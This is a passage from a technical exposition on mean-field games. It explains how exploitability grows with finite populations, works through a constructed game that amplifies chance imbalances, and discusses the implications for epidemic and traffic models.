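or H³/√N if L = 1. The proof follows the deviation from the predicted flow, as in mean-field control, but it has to compare two returns with their mean-field values, one for an agent that follows the policy and one for an agent that deviates.

The fraction (1 − L^H)/(1 − L) is at most 1/(1 − L) for any horizon H if L is below 1, but grows exponentially with H if L is above 1. The table shows how many agents are enough to guarantee exploitability below 0.2, which is 1% of the largest possible return, in a game with 10 states, 20 steps and L_r = 0.1. It uses the paper's explicit constants and takes L = 1 + L_T.

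| L_T | Sufficient number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62 million |
| 0.1 | 900 million |
| 0.5 | 4 trillion |

Far fewer agents are often enough. In the two-road game with N drivers, suppose the others follow the equilibrium policy of choosing road A with probability 0.75. The expected trip then takes 0.75 + 0.25/N hours for a driver who always takes A and 0.75 + 0.75/N hours for one who always takes B. Always taking A therefore saves 0.125/N hours compared with the equilibrium policy, or 4.5 seconds with 100 drivers. The error is proportional to 1/N because travel times are linear in the load, so random variations cancel on average and only the driver's own contribution to the load remains.

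The error from computing an equilibrium adds to the error from having a finite population. If a policy has exploitability δ in the mean-field game, its exploitability in the game with N agents is at most 2δ plus terms of order 1/√N and 1/N. A planner with only a thousand agents may therefore gain little from solving the mean-field game to many decimal places.

### A game that magnifies chance

The exponential factor can reflect how a game actually behaves, not just a weakness of the proof. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which population-dependent transitions amplify tiny random differences into a completely different outcome.

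Agents are on the left or on the right, with probability one half each at the start. Every round has two steps. First, each agent chooses action A or B, and four of the six states record its side and its choice. Then every agent moves to the left with probability

½ + 8(x − ½), cut off at 0 and 1

where x is the share of agents that were on the left. The agent's own side and action make no difference to this probability. In an infinite population, x is exactly ½ and stays there forever.

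With a million agents, x typically differs from ½ by 0.05 percentage points at the start. Each round multiplies the difference by about eight. If 50.05% of agents start on the left, the share rises to about 50.4%, 53.2% and 75.6% over the next three rounds, and after the fourth all agents are on the left. With a billion agents, this takes only one more round.

Action A gives a reward equal to the share of agents on the agent's own side, and action B gives the share on the other side, each divided by the larger of the two shares. When the sides are equal, both actions give 1, and small additional rewards make an even mixture of A and B the only equilibrium. Once everyone is on the same side, A gives 1 and B gives 0. Agents that follow the mean-field equilibrium then receive ½ per round on average, while an agent that always chooses A receives 1. Over 30 steps, or 15 rounds, the million agents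 spend the last 11 rounds on the same side, so an agent that always chooses A receives about 5.5 more than one that follows the equilibrium.

The general theorem states that exploitability remains of order H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion for H = 30. The constants in the proof are loose, so this figure shows only how the requirement scales. With N = 2^H, the explicit lower bound is positive only for horizons above about 2,200 steps, but the calculation above shows that the mean-field approximation fails in this game at much shorter horizons. Yardim and colleagues add that a more complicated game with Lipschitz constant L_T can require nearly L_T^H agents.

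The finite game has a simple policy that is hard to exploit over a long horizon. Always choosing A in the first step of each round has an average exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/H. The mean-field equilibrium does not lead to this policy because the two sides never become unequal in the infinite population.

### Stationary games and patient agents

For stationary equilibria, Yardim and colleagues prove an upper bound of order 1/((1 − γ)³ √N), provided that the population update never increases the distance between two populations. Without this condition, they construct games in which the exploitability is at least of order

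N^(−log₂(1/γ))

for discount factors above about 0.71. In these games, chance differences take about log₂ N steps to grow to full size. The discount factor reduces rewards that far ahead by γ^(log₂ N), which is the same expression in another form. A million agents stay close to balance for about 20 steps, and 0.99^20 is about 0.82.

The table compares this lower bound with the usual 1/√N, leaving out constants.

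| Number of agents | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.032 |
| 1 million | 0.0032 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.00018 | 0.043 | 0.74 | 0.00003 |

At γ = 0.99, a million agents reduce the bound by only 18%, and halving it takes almost 6 × 10^20 agents. The construction changes slightly with N, so the table describes the worst game for each population size, not how a single game changes as agents join.

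### When chance matters in applied models

The exponential lower bound cannot apply when transitions do not depend on μ, as in crowd motion where density affects only rewards. Agents that follow the same policy then move independently, and the typical error in each share stays of order 1/√N at every step. The error also stays limited when transitions depend on μ but the population update does not increase distances between distributions, or when the horizon is short.

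Epidemics lie between these cases. In the outbreak without recovery from the discussion of exploration, everyone goes out and the risk of infection is 0.50 times the infected share. If each of 1,000 people is infected at the start with probability 1%, the initial number of cases typically differs from 10 by about three. The flow equation predicts that 41% are infected after ten steps if the outbreak starts with 10 cases, but 32% if it starts with 7 and 49% if it starts with 13. In a population of a million, the same kind of variation changes the result by only about 0.3 percentage points. Errors also grow only temporarily, because differences shrink again once most people are infected, whereas nothing in the constructed game restores the balance between the two sides.

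Traffic can come closer to the constructed game if travel times rise steeply near a link's capacity. L_T is 5 in the earlier example of such a link. A small excess of cars can then cause a delay that keeps more cars on the link. Imbalances can also grow when the dynamics push agents away from crowds, if the dynamics react too strongly. In the stationary construction, agents on the crowded side are more likely to switch sides, but too many of them move, so the imbalance changes direction and grows each time.

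Agents that observe the current distribution can avoid part of the loss. In the constructed game, an agent that sees which side is larger chooses A on that side and B on the other, and receives about 1 in every round. A master policy can react in this way, unlike the usual mean-field equilibrium, but training it on the infinite model helps only if the training includes unbalanced populations like those that arise by chance when the population is finite.
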